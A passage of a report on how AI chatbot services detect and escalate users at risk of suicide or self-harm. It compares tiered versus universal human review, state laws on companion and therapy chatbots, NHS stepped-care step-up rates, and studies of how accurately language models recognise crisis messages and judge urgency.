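| ChatGPT, safety summaries | Earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others | Trend | Software | The notes expire |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Stated or predicted age under 18 | Stated age or pattern of use | Software | The user proves their age or turns 18 |
| ChatGPT, parent alerts | Serious self-harm concern or disordered eating | Unclear; one test suggests a trend | Reviewers, then the parent | Either person unlinks, or the teenager turns 18 |
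| ChatGPT, Trusted Contact | Talk of suicide or self-harm that suggests serious danger | Conversation | Reviewers, then the contact | The user or the contact ends the arrangement |
| Claude, crisis banner | Possible suicidal thoughts, or suicide as a theme | Conversation | The user chooses whether to seek help | No lasting change |
| Gemini for children | The user is a child | Neither | Software filters replies | No individual escalation to reverse |

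A system that reacts to single messages can respond within seconds and doesn't need to label anyone, but it can miss someone whose messages each seem ordinary while their situation gets steadily worse. A system that follows trends is more likely to detect this, but it needs a history and so may be slow to react to someone new. A service therefore needs both, and either should be able to trigger escalation on its own.

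A service can detect some trends without anyone reading a conversation. The lawsuit against Google alleges that the girl was exchanging thousands of messages a month with the chatbot by March 2026. Heavy use could prompt a check-in, though it doesn't prove distress. Grow Therapy's clinicians similarly review unusually long conversations more often.

Grow Therapy is the only service in the table where someone with clinical training decides when to remove a restriction. In ChatGPT, the extra caution ends when a note expires, a user proves their age or someone unlinks an account, and none of these events shows that the person is safer.

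None of these measures tracks symptom scores over time, so someone who talks to a chatbot about feeling low every night for three months but never mentions suicide could stay in the lowest tier throughout.

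## The case for the same oversight of every user

When software picks out worrying conversations, the rest get little human review. Some critics think a user's protection should not depend on how the software rates them. NHS England abandoned risk labels for a similar reason, because people in danger often get a low rating.

People who favor the same oversight for every user want different forms of it. Some clinicians want a person to review everything an AI system tells a patient. Some American states have set minimum duties that companies owe all their users, and others bar AI from providing therapy unless a licensed professional is responsible for it.

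### Reading every message

Researchers at Dartmouth College reviewed every message in the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). They recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them the chatbot straight away and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

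Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 points on the waiting list. The difference of 3.5 points is a better estimate of the benefit because it accounts for improvement without Therabot. The trial doesn't show how Therabot compares with a therapist or a simple self-help course, because it compared Therabot only with a waiting list.

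MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, who co-led the project, personally monitored all the messages. According to *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025), investigators and trained clinicians examined every response and contacted participants after inappropriate ones. They therefore corrected replies only after participants had received them.

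Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a bad reply, such as one that gave medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, and staff intervened about once per thousand messages. At 30 seconds for each message and its reply, a reviewer would need a little over two hours per participant. That is slightly more than the one to two hours of therapist time that guided self-help takes, so a clinic could afford it, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could not.

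Everyone who used Therabot had this protection, so we can't tell how much difference it made. The trial does show that even a chatbot built by a clinical team for this purpose sometimes needed correcting.

In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Jacobson provisionally concludes that the amount of oversight should depend on the evidence that a system is safe and effective, and that no generative AI is yet ready to treat diagnosed conditions on its own. Arthur Kleinman, another contributor, insists that a human must always be involved, partly because AI can't evaluate its own workings without bias. Hank Greely would require a human until developers prove that care is at least as good without one, though he adds that human involvement might sometimes make care worse.

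The American Psychological Association (APA) published ethical guidance in 2025 for psychologists who use AI in their practice. Scult and colleagues cite it as emphasising substantive clinician oversight. Reviewing every reply doesn't necessarily meet that standard, because a clinician may approve hundreds of harmless replies without thinking about them. The APA has also addressed products that people use without a psychologist. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the APA warned the Federal Trade Commission and lawmakers in March 2025 about chatbots that mimic therapists, and called for safety features and crisis protocols in the apps.

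### Whether reviewers can stay alert

Scult and colleagues, who helped design Grow Therapy's system of selective review, argue that full review may make patients less safe. They say that even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes, and cite *Researches on the Measurement of Human Performance*, by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In his best-known experiment, observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps and had to respond when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and about a quarter in the second. After that, their performance got only slightly worse.

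Reviewers also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, which is known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell even among the most experienced, from about 82% to about 45%.

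Someone who reads fluent, sympathetic chatbot replies all day may have both problems. Staff in the Therabot trial corrected about one reply in every 2,000. At that rate, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each reply would find one that needed correcting about every 17 hours.

Still, Mackworth's observers had only a moment to notice each double step on the dial, whereas someone reviewing conversations can reread a message. Reviewers can also take breaks and work short shifts, and a service can insert known failures into their queue to check whether they notice them.

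Selective review has a different weakness, because reviewers never see the conversations the filter misses. Szoke (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested an automated monitor on 100 conversations clinicians wrote for the study. It detected every user who expressed thoughts of self-harm, but missed about a quarter of the conversations in which the AI therapist responded badly to such thoughts. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 46%.

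If a service used this monitor as its filter and its reviewers recognised 95% of the bad responses in the conversations they read, the monitor and reviewers together would catch about 70% of all bad responses (0.74 × 0.95). Reviewers who read everything would catch more as long as they missed fewer than 30%, and even Mackworth's tired observers missed fewer than that. The tasks are too different for this to predict how real reviewers would perform, but it shows that fading attention isn't enough to rule out full review, and that cost is a stronger objection.

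### The same legal minimum for everyone

New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are roughly those that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. The table compares the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the New York Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).

| Duty | California | New York |
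|---|---|---|
| Refer users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm | All users | All users |
| Disclose that the chatbot is not human | All users if they could be misled; known minors in every case | All users |
| Repeat the reminder every three hours | Known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | All users |
| Take measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions | Known minors | No such duty |
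| Warn that the chatbot may not suit some minors | All users | No such duty |
| Publish the crisis protocol | Yes | No such duty |
| Report the number of crisis referrals, and the protocols, to the state each year | From July 2027 | No such duty |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

In September, California's governor signed another set of bills to protect children, which include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

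The most important duty, the crisis referral, covers adults and children in both states. But neither law requires a person to read what users write, and the referral depends on the user saying something the software recognises. So in practice, people who hide their distress get less help under these laws than other users.

California's yearly reports won't show how many people a company missed. The company has to describe its protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts, but the only figure it must give is the number of referrals it made. A high number could mean that its software is good at recognising danger, that the software raises many false alarms, or that the company has many users.

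It is also unclear which chatbots the laws cover. California's law covers any system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. New York's narrower law covers systems designed to simulate a relationship, including by asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and exempts those designed and marketed mainly for research or efficiency. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT seems more likely to fall under California's law than New York's.

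*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve state laws and finds that all of them require disclosure and a crisis protocol. All but New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors. As of September 2026, only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

According to Tobey and colleagues, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs also continue to file cases alleging that chatbot use caused self-harm, violence and emotional dependency. If these cases succeed, the courts could in effect set a minimum standard for chatbots that the companion laws don't clearly cover.

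### Therapy only under a licensed professional

Illinois, Nevada and Utah were the first states to pass laws about AI in mental health care, all in 2025. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* groups Illinois and Nevada together because both stop AI from doing a professional's job. In Illinois, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They can use AI for administrative work, but it may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Nevada bars companies from offering AI that provides services that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided them, and from claiming that their AI can provide such care.

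Utah is more permissive. It allows mental health chatbots that make the required disclosures, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Utah also restricts what companies can do with users' health information. All three laws cover adults as well as children.

*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) adds Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, although Rhode Island's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. These states mostly rely on their power to license professionals. This has a political advantage, because a federal executive order discourages states from regulating AI directly. A New Hampshire senator who tried the same approach described it to Valley News (2026) as "perhaps a workaround".

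The laws differ in how closely the professional must be involved. Tennessee's law only forbids AI that claims to be a qualified mental health professional. Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) forbids therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with a client unless the therapist takes part in real time. Grow Therapy's AI coach, which talks to clients between sessions, seems to break this rule if its conversations count as therapeutic. The company presents them as practice and reflection rather than treatment, and whether the coach complies could depend on that distinction.

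Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) requires a professional who uses AI to review and approve any mental health services. Valley News interprets this as requiring someone to check the advice before it reaches the patient, although the act doesn't specify when the review must happen. Under the act, reassurance or empathy in response to distress can also count as therapeutic communication. Read broadly, this could cover much of what general-purpose chatbots do every day. The bill's sponsor, Daisy Berbeco, said it was "not to regulate companies", but the text forbids corporations from offering mental health services without a professional and lets the attorney general and private parties sue them.

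Supporters of these laws want someone to be accountable for the patient. Dominic Candido, a psychologist interviewed by Valley News, points out that he has a duty to act in his patients' best interests and an app does not. He also worries that constant access can make people dependent.

However, banning AI therapy doesn't give people access to a therapist. In the APA's 2025 survey, nearly half of psychologists had no openings for new patients. Some of the people they turn away will probably talk to a general-purpose chatbot instead, and Heinz sees a big difference between using such a chatbot for mental health symptoms and using Therabot. Vermont's law allows approved research, so researchers could study Therabot there, but the company behind it couldn't offer it directly to the public.

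Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval would let regulators judge a product on its evidence. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the FDA classifies some AI mental health apps as medical devices, but it often doesn't classify general-purpose and wellness products that way. The agency had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health when its advisory committee met to discuss them in November 2025. Heinz told Valley News in August 2026 that he doubts Therabot will ever win approval, because the FDA is used to products that stay the same, while tools like Therabot keep changing. Vermont's law would require a professional to prescribe or recommend even an authorised product.

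Formal safety work can be expensive, as Alison Darcy found with Woebot, an earlier mental health chatbot. Her company had a safety committee chaired by an outside physician, a doctoral-level head of monitoring and a large supporting staff. The company detected no serious adverse events among more than 1.5 million people, though some may have gone unreported. Darcy supports this kind of oversight but warns that if it becomes too slow and expensive, developers may act as if no rules applied to them.

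### A minimum with tiers above it

A service can give everyone the same basic protection and still pay closer attention to some people. NHS Talking Therapies, for example, measures every patient's progress but moves only those who don't improve to more intensive treatment. An AI support service could similarly keep the same basic checks and safeguards for every user, including those rated low-risk, and add human attention when a conversation seems worrying.

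Tobey and colleagues report that laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require both crisis protocols for everyone and escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. If someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has given them crisis resources, Oregon requires the company to use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does next. Only repeating the same helpline number would probably not meet that requirement.

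People who accept this combination can still disagree about how much human review the minimum should include. Suppose a service with a million users, 1,500 of them at risk, uses the imaginary test from the first section, which misses 150 of the people at risk. If staff can review 6,000 users a week and read only flagged conversations, they will see about 715 people at risk each week. If they spend a tenth of their time on randomly chosen users whom the test hasn't flagged, they will see about 71 fewer of the flagged people at risk each week, and will find one of the missed people only about once every 11 weeks.

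A small amount of human review for everyone therefore does very little for the individual users the software misses. These users would gain more from safeguards cheap enough to apply to every conversation. The most useful may be a tested standard for the chatbot's replies, because it can protect people even when nobody has recognised they are in danger.

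## Are people who fail to improve noticed and moved up?

Stepped care gives some people less treatment than they need at first and relies on the service to notice and offer them more. Under NHS England's *Talking therapies for anxiety and depression* (2025), anyone who doesn't fully recover with low-intensity treatment should move up to a high-intensity course. Far fewer people move up than should under this rule.

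### How many people move up

In the StratCare trial, 289 patients in the stepped care group started on low-intensity treatment. Delgadillo and colleagues report that 28 of them, or about 10%, later had high-intensity treatment. They give the figure as 7.6% because they divide the 28 by all 368 patients in the group, including those who started on high-intensity treatment. They use a different denominator for the stratified group, so the counts are a better guide than their percentages.

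Few patients moved up, even though low-intensity treatment had not worked for many of the others. Of the 348 patients in the stepped group who started above a clinical threshold, 196 had not reliably recovered by their last session. If recovery was equally common at both levels of treatment, roughly 140 people had only low-intensity treatment and finished without recovering, five times as many as moved up. Some of them will have dropped out or turned down more therapy, but the trial doesn't show how many were never offered it.

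Early records from the English programme suggest a higher rate. Lucock, Barkham and colleagues (2017) report in *The Role of Practice Research Networks (PRN) in the Development and Implementation* that a median of 28% of patients moved up in the first year, with wide variation between services. Stochl, Soneson and colleagues (2022) give a later figure for two NHS trusts in *Determinants of patient-reported outcome trajectories and symptomatic recovery*, but it combines moves up and down.

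| Setting | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| StratCare trial, stepped group | 28 of the 289 patients who started low moved up | 10% |
| NHS programme, 2008–09 | Patients who moved up in the middle-ranking service | 28% |
| Two NHS trusts, 2018 | 9,544 of 28,810 patients moved up or down | 33% |

It isn't clear whether the 28% is a share of all patients or only of those who started at the lower level. If it is a share of all patients, the rate among those who started at the lower level was higher than 28%. The first-year data may also undercount people who needed both levels. *Enhancing Recovery Rates* (Gyani, Shafran and colleagues, 2013) analysed only patients who had finished treatment by the end of that year, and people who have two treatments take longer to finish.

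Gyani and colleagues also found that services with higher step-up rates had higher rates of reliable recovery. This supports the idea that many services move up too few people. But services with higher step-up rates may also have had more therapists or shorter queues, and the analysis can't fully separate these explanations.

The latest national figures, in the highlights of NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026), show that 674,683 referrals finished a course of treatment and that 50.1% moved to recovery, but the highlights don't include a step-up rate. It can't be worked out from the recovery rate either, because someone who has three sessions of guided self-help followed by three of cognitive behavioural therapy counts as finishing a single course of treatment, as NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression,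 Annual reports, 2024-25* explains. It would be more useful to know how many people finish low-intensity treatment still above the threshold, and what share of them then start high-intensity treatment.

### Nobody notices

Therapists are bad at predicting which of their patients will get worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which clinicians expected 3 of their 550 patients to deteriorate. Forty did, so the clinicians missed at least 37 of them.

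Progress feedback is meant to correct this. Patients fill in a questionnaire regularly, and the clinician sees how the scores change. The more advanced systems also send an alert when a patient is not on track:

1. The software uses the records of earlier patients to work out how scores usually change during treatment.
2. It draws a boundary around that expected course, to allow for ordinary ups and downs.
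3. It compares each new score with the boundary and alerts the clinician if the patient's symptoms are worse than the boundary allows.

Suppose that earlier patients who started with Ruth's PHQ-9 score of 14 averaged 9 by week six, with a standard deviation of 4. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a service flagging the worst tenth would set its boundary 1.28 standard deviations above the average, at about 14.1. A score of 15 or more would trigger an alert. Ruth scored 13, so her therapist would get no alert, even though her service's step-up rule moved her to full therapy. Such alerts find people doing much worse than expected, but can miss people who stay unwell.

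A simpler system has the same weakness. In *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* (Lucock, Halstead and colleagues, 2015), therapists in two English services got a traffic-light report after the fourth session. The report was red if the patient's score on a 40-point distress scale had worsened by at least 5 points, green if it had improved by at least 5, and amber otherwise.

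By the end of therapy, 118 of the 202 courses of treatment had produced no reliable improvement. Only 21 of these had a red light after session four, while 81 had amber and 16 had green. If the services had treated amber as a warning too, they would have flagged 102 of the 118, but also 40 of the 84 courses that ended in reliable improvement.

On average, progress feedback helps a little. In the largest meta-analysis that de Jong and colleagues discuss, which covers 58 studies, feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations overall and by 0.17 for patients who were not on track. By the conversion used earlier, both effects are less than one point on the PHQ-9.

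When clinicians also get guidance on what to do, the benefit for patients who are not on track rises to between 0.35 and 0.49 standard deviations, or about two points. This guidance may include manuals, videos or extra questionnaires that help the clinician find out why therapy has stalled. The patient may not trust the therapist, for example, or may have just lost a job.

Alerts alone have a weaker record. De Jong and colleagues cite recent studies in which alerts had no benefit. These studies suggest that a warning without instructions for solving the problem can be demoralising. In one randomised trial, alerts improved results for patients who were not on track, but the clinicians had also learned how to work through obstacles with their supervisors. Some studies found no effect or possible harm for people with very severe problems.

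Estimates of the average effect may be too high or too low. Many trials used the same questionnaire to give feedback and to measure success, and patients may answer differently when they know their therapist is watching the score. But many clinicians in these trials didn't use the feedback as intended, which would make it look less effective than it could be.

### The patient leaves first

A step-up rule can only help people who are still in treatment when it applies. In the stepped group of the StratCare trial, the median patient attended five sessions, and 107 of 348 dropped out. A rule like Ruth's, which takes effect at week six, would come too late for many of them. *Outcomes of telephone-delivered low-intensity cognitive behaviour therapy (LiCBT)* reports that 253 of the 680 people who started an Australian programme for recent hospital patients did not complete treatment.

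National statistics don't reliably show how many people leave early. According to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors*, 36.2% of referrals that ended in June 2026 had finished a course of treatment. The other 63.8% includes people who only needed an assessment or advice, as well as people who dropped out. The 36.2% can also include people who left early, because two sessions are enough to count as a course.

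*A Novel and Integrated Digitally Supported System of Care*, a paper from the team behind the American student programme STAND, argues that typical stepped care moves up only patients who stay actively engaged. It makes no provision for those who stop coming, though some may have left because the treatment wasn't helping. The English programme measures symptoms at every session, so its services could telephone everyone whose last score before leaving was still above the threshold.

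### Staff don't act on the scores

Lucock and colleagues asked therapists what they did with the traffic-light reports. In 142 responses, the therapists usually agreed that the report reflected the patient's progress, and in 64% they found it helpful. Yet they seldom discussed the report with a supervisor, and very rarely changed the treatment or opened the manual that came with the report. The reports mattered most when patients were getting worse, but therapists tended to explore them with those patients less often.

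Some reports never arrived. The smaller of the two services produced them in time for 55 of 58 courses of treatment, but the larger did so for only 147 of 222. The larger service had several sites and too little administrative support, and it reorganised during the study.

The therapists had some reason to hesitate. They pointed out that patients can feel worse for a while when they start working on a trauma or facing something they fear, and 5 of the 26 people with a red light ended up reliably better. Lucock and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that therapists may dislike bad news because they want to see themselves as effective.

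Overall, 42% of courses ended in reliable improvement, compared with 37% in a neighbouring service without feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison was not randomised. Patients in the feedback group were more distressed at the start and had fewer sessions, so the benefit of feedback may be larger than the 5-point difference.

A written rule for moving patients up leaves less room for hesitation. In *Stepping Up*, Nicholas, Ringland and colleagues (2019) looked more closely at the American trial in which Mohr and colleagues compared stepped care with telephone therapy. Patients qualified for telephone therapy if their PHQ-9 score stayed above the current cut-off for two weeks in a row. Of the 151 people who began the online course, 36 qualified, and all of them agreed to move up. That is 24%, more than twice the rate in the StratCare trial.

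The written rule is probably only part of the reason. Patients in the American trial also kept the same therapist and had a place ready when they qualified, and the researchers paid them to complete assessments. An ordinary service that copied the rule without these advantages might get a much lower rate.

Nicholas and colleagues found that patients' initial preferences also somewhat predicted who would move up. Of the 50 people who had wanted telephone therapy from the start, 18 later moved up, compared with 18 of the 101 who had preferred the online course or had no preference. The difference was only just statistically significant. The two groups had similar levels of depression at the start, so initial severity doesn't explain it. A service could therefore ask people at the start what they want and more closely monitor those whose preference it can't meet.

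### The next step has a queue

Even a small shortage of places produces a long wait if it lasts. Suppose 25 patients a month qualify for high-intensity therapy and the service has room for 20. The queue grows by five a month and reaches 120 after two years, so a new patient would wait six months. In practice, the queue might stay shorter because some people give up waiting, which would make the shortage look less serious than it is.

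Staff may also respond by changing who qualifies for more intensive treatment. The service that Boyd and colleagues studied did this when its queue led it to start nearly everyone on low-intensity treatment. Its results improved, but capacity can easily override clinical criteria in this way. If a service tightened its step-up rule for the same reason, its records would show fewer people in need of more treatment.

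England's best-known waiting-time figure covers the wait for a first treatment, not the later wait to move up to a more intensive one. NHS England reports that 89.1% of patients in 2025–26 started treatment within six weeks, down from 91.6% the year before. A patient who starts guided self-help after three weeks and later waits five months for a therapist still counts as having started within six weeks.

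Clark, Canvin and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)*, found that areas with longer waits had worse results. In 2014–15, average waits ranged from about 7 to 124 days. After adjustment for deprivation and several service features, the odds of reliable recovery were about 26% higher at the shortest wait than at the longest. These were also waits for a first treatment. A second wait may be even harder for someone who has just had a treatment that didn't work, but these figures can't show whether it is.

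### The patient has to start again with someone new

In England, patients who move up normally get a new therapist, who has to get to know them and plan the treatment afresh. Thew and colleagues tested the alternative mentioned earlier, in which one therapist trained at both levels treats the patient throughout. In their main comparison, 37 patients treated this way finished 121 days sooner than 171 matched patients who had low-intensity and then high-intensity treatment, and used 8.6 hours of therapist time instead of 13.5. If sessions were weekly, the four sessions saved would account for only about a month of the difference, so much of the rest was probably time spent waiting.

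Nobody in the matched group had recovered on the low step, whereas some of the 37 might have needed only low-intensity methods, which would shorten the 37's average treatment. But the matched patients had stayed through two treatments, so they were probably more motivated than average, which would skew the comparison the other way.

The higher recovery rate with one therapist could be due to chance. The odds ratio was 1.43, but with so few patients the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.82 to 2.51. Reliable improvement was about equally common (64.9% with one therapist against 67.3%). Reliable deterioration was about twice as common with one therapist (13.5%, or five people, against 6.5%), but with such small numbers that could also be chance.

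Thew and colleagues made a second comparison, with patients who had started at the low step, whether or not they later moved up. This is fairer to stepped care because it includes people who needed only the low step.

| | One therapist (35 patients) | Ordinary stepped care (171 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable recovery | 54.3% | 43.4% |
| Dropout | 22.9% | 43.6% |
| Length of treatment | 149 days | 138 days |
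| Therapist time per patient | 8.7 hours | 6.4 hours |

Using a single therapist saved no time in this study. With 1,000 therapist hours, a service would get about 62 reliable recoveries from the single-therapist approach and 68 from ordinary stepped care. The single-therapist hours would also cost more because a therapist with high-intensity training would work all of them. The lower dropout rate is the most promising result, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers matched more controls to each patient.

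The approach therefore seems most useful for people who are likely to need both low- and high-intensity treatment. These patients all had at least one feature that had predicted poor results from low-intensity treatment, such as a problem lasting more than two years. Thew and colleagues estimate that at least half of England's high-intensity cognitive behavioural therapists are already trained in both, and in Norway's version of the programme the same therapists provide both.

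### The same failures in AI support services

An AI support service could fail at each of these points. The first two failures would be especially hard to fix, because chatbot users have no appointments to miss and seldom fill in the same questionnaire twice.

| Failure | In an AI support service | What the service would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | The service has no earlier symptom score for comparison | Symptoms at the start and at regular intervals, on the same questionnaire |
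| The person leaves first | The user stops writing and nobody knows why | How a random sample of these users are doing |
| Staff don't act | Reviewers dismiss a warning, or the company raises the threshold | How many users meet the step-up rule, and how many actually move up |
| The next step has a queue | The user gets a helpline number and a long wait | Time from the warning to a conversation with a human helper |
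| The relationship breaks | The user has to explain everything again to a stranger | How many users reach the helper, stay in contact and improve |

Conversations are a poor substitute for a symptom score, because people can sound hopeful at the end of a chat without getting better. The amount of use is also ambiguous, since people may write more because the chatbot helps them or because they are getting worse.

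A company could identify people who aren't improving by inviting those who regularly use its chatbot for emotional support to complete the PHQ-9 when they start and every two weeks afterwards. Patients in Lucock and colleagues' study filled in forms at every session and rated the acceptability of the time this took at 6.2 out of 7 on average, although only 56 of the 179 people who received the survey replied. Chatbot users may be less willing to fill in forms, since many came for a conversation and not for treatment. The company would also need a plan for responding at any hour to worrying answers to the PHQ-9's ninth question, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm.

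A user who stops responding may have recovered, got worse or switched to another product. Suppose 1,000 people complete a first questionnaire but only 400 complete another at week six, and 240 of those have improved. The company could announce that 60% of its users get better. But the true figure would be 24% if none of the 600 who didn't respond had improved, and 84% if all of them had. The company could narrow this range by contacting a random sample of the 600. If it reached 60 people and 24 of them had improved, its best estimate for all 1,000 users would be 48%. That estimate would be reliable only if the company reached nearly everyone in the sample, because the people who don't reply a second time may be the ones doing worst.

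STAND comes closer to what an AI service would need, although it uses online courses, coaches and clinicians instead of a chatbot. Students completed an online symptom test every week or two, and the programme was designed to follow them for 40 weeks. If a student's score had worsened by 30% on two tests in a row, staff contacted the student to arrange more intensive care. If signs of suicide risk were above a set level, a 24-hour crisis service tried up to three times to reach the student.

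Only 5 of the 377 students who received care in the two lower treatment tiers moved up to a clinician. The researchers take this to mean that they had placed students well at the start, but the rule for moving students up may also have missed people. A student who began with a depression score of 60 would have triggered it only by reaching 78, not by staying at 60. Among students in the middle tier who completed at least four lessons, only 33 of 106 had improved by 30% on depression, although some had few symptoms at the start. The researchers suggest that some students in this tier might have done better with more intensive care.

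Many students also stopped answering after the online course, so the results for the lower tiers cover only about eight weeks. An AI service that copied STAND would need a rule for people who stay the same as well as for those who get worse, and would have to follow up with people who stop replying.

Software could apply such a rule more consistently than Lucock and colleagues' therapists did. But when it identifies someone who isn't improving, a person or another service has to offer something different. If the company can provide only another helpline number, the warning will do little good, much like an alert that reaches a therapist without any guidance. The company could also raise the threshold whenever its reviewers fell behind, and outsiders would notice only if it published how many users met the original rule.

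Moving from a chatbot to a human helper may be harder than changing therapists, because a user who has confided in a chatbot for months may never have told a person any of it. Grow Therapy avoids part of this problem by alerting a therapist who already knows the client. A general-purpose chatbot could offer to write a summary for the user to check and share with a new helper, and could keep talking to the user while they wait. A company could test the summary by offering it to a random half of the users it refers, then comparing how many in each half are still in touch with the helper a month later.

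## Can an AI system tell which users are at risk?

A company's software can be designed to recognise explicit statements of danger, such as "I'm going to end my life tonight", or to infer danger from a long history that contains no such statement. For example, a man might tell a chatbot in March that he is sleeping badly, in April that he has stopped seeing friends, and in May that he has written down all his passwords for his sister. Each message could be ordinary on its own, and only someone who remembered all three would worry.

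Software is now good at recognising when users say openly that they are at risk. There is much weaker evidence that it can infer risk from a user's history, and clinical models for predicting suicide from health records miss more than half of the people who die by suicide.

### Recognising what someone says now

The highest scores come from simulated messages. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter made by the health technology company Verily on 1,800 messages written by language models. Half of the messages described a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or abuse. Two clinicians at Verily labelled the messages. The filter detected 99.0% of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others.

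This test was easy because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger openly, and the harmless ones were about things like appointments, insurance and test results. A real service has to tell a suicidal user from one who is grieving, joking or writing a novel. Nelson and colleagues also tested the filter on 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset on suicide and self-harm. It detected 98.2% of the crises in that set but wrongly flagged 14.1% of the other messages.

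OpenAI's public moderation tool, which isn't necessarily what ChatGPT uses, detected 41.9% of the crisis messages in Verily's set. The share it detected ranged from 9.7% for one kind of crisis to 91.6% for another, partly because the tool doesn't cover every kind in the set.

Real conversations are harder to get. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* that most datasets come from public forums such as Reddit, where people openly ask for help. In private, people express suicidal thoughts in more ambiguous and conflicted ways.

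The best recent evidence from a working service comes from Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,000 real conversations drawn at random, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It flagged a September conversation if any of the four checks found such signs, but a December one only if at least three did. To test the model under the stricter rule, clinicians read 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing which ones it had flagged. They found such signs in six. The model had flagged all six, along with five in which the clinicians found no such signs.

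A perfect score on six cases is weak evidence, because the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The specificity of 99.2% is much more certain. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash.

Software does much worse when it has to rate how much danger a person is in. *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring* reports that language models identified only 38% to 44% of the high-risk cases in 100 real transcripts from a German youth crisis line, depending on how the researchers worded the instructions. Four experts had rated the transcripts on a nursing scale for suicide risk, according to *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*. Most people who contact a crisis line are distressed, so alarming words do little to distinguish those at high risk.

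| System | Data | Who labelled it | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 1,800 simulated messages | Two clinicians | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Verily's filter | 794 messages from NVIDIA's dataset | Two clinicians | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 1,800 simulated messages | Two clinicians | 41.9% | 99.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 794 messages from NVIDIA's dataset | Two clinicians | 88.2% | 89.9% |
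| Ash's judge | 600 real conversations | Clinicians | 100% (6 of 6) | 99.2% |
| Language models rating high risk | 100 real crisis-line transcripts | Four experts | 38–44% | About 80% |

Results can also depend on how a company asks its software the question. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) compared a language model's overall verdicts with those of a system of rules based on clinicians' decisions. They agreed on only 104 of 294 short conversations. The false alarm rate for crises was 28.4% for the language model and 48.1% for the rules. The language model also flagged 55 chatbot replies as needing a crisis resource when they already contained one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of the 55.

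### Judging how urgent it is

A tiered service depends on identifying which users can wait. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots 112 simulated cases at four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. Each case was one long message containing all the relevant facts.

The chatbots recognised most emergencies but rated 23 of 415 (5.5%) as less urgent than they were, each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. Their explanations often noted that the person was deteriorating badly but cited the lack of active suicidal intent or violence. They also reported high confidence in all 23 answers, so a service that sent only uncertain cases to a person would miss such mistakes.

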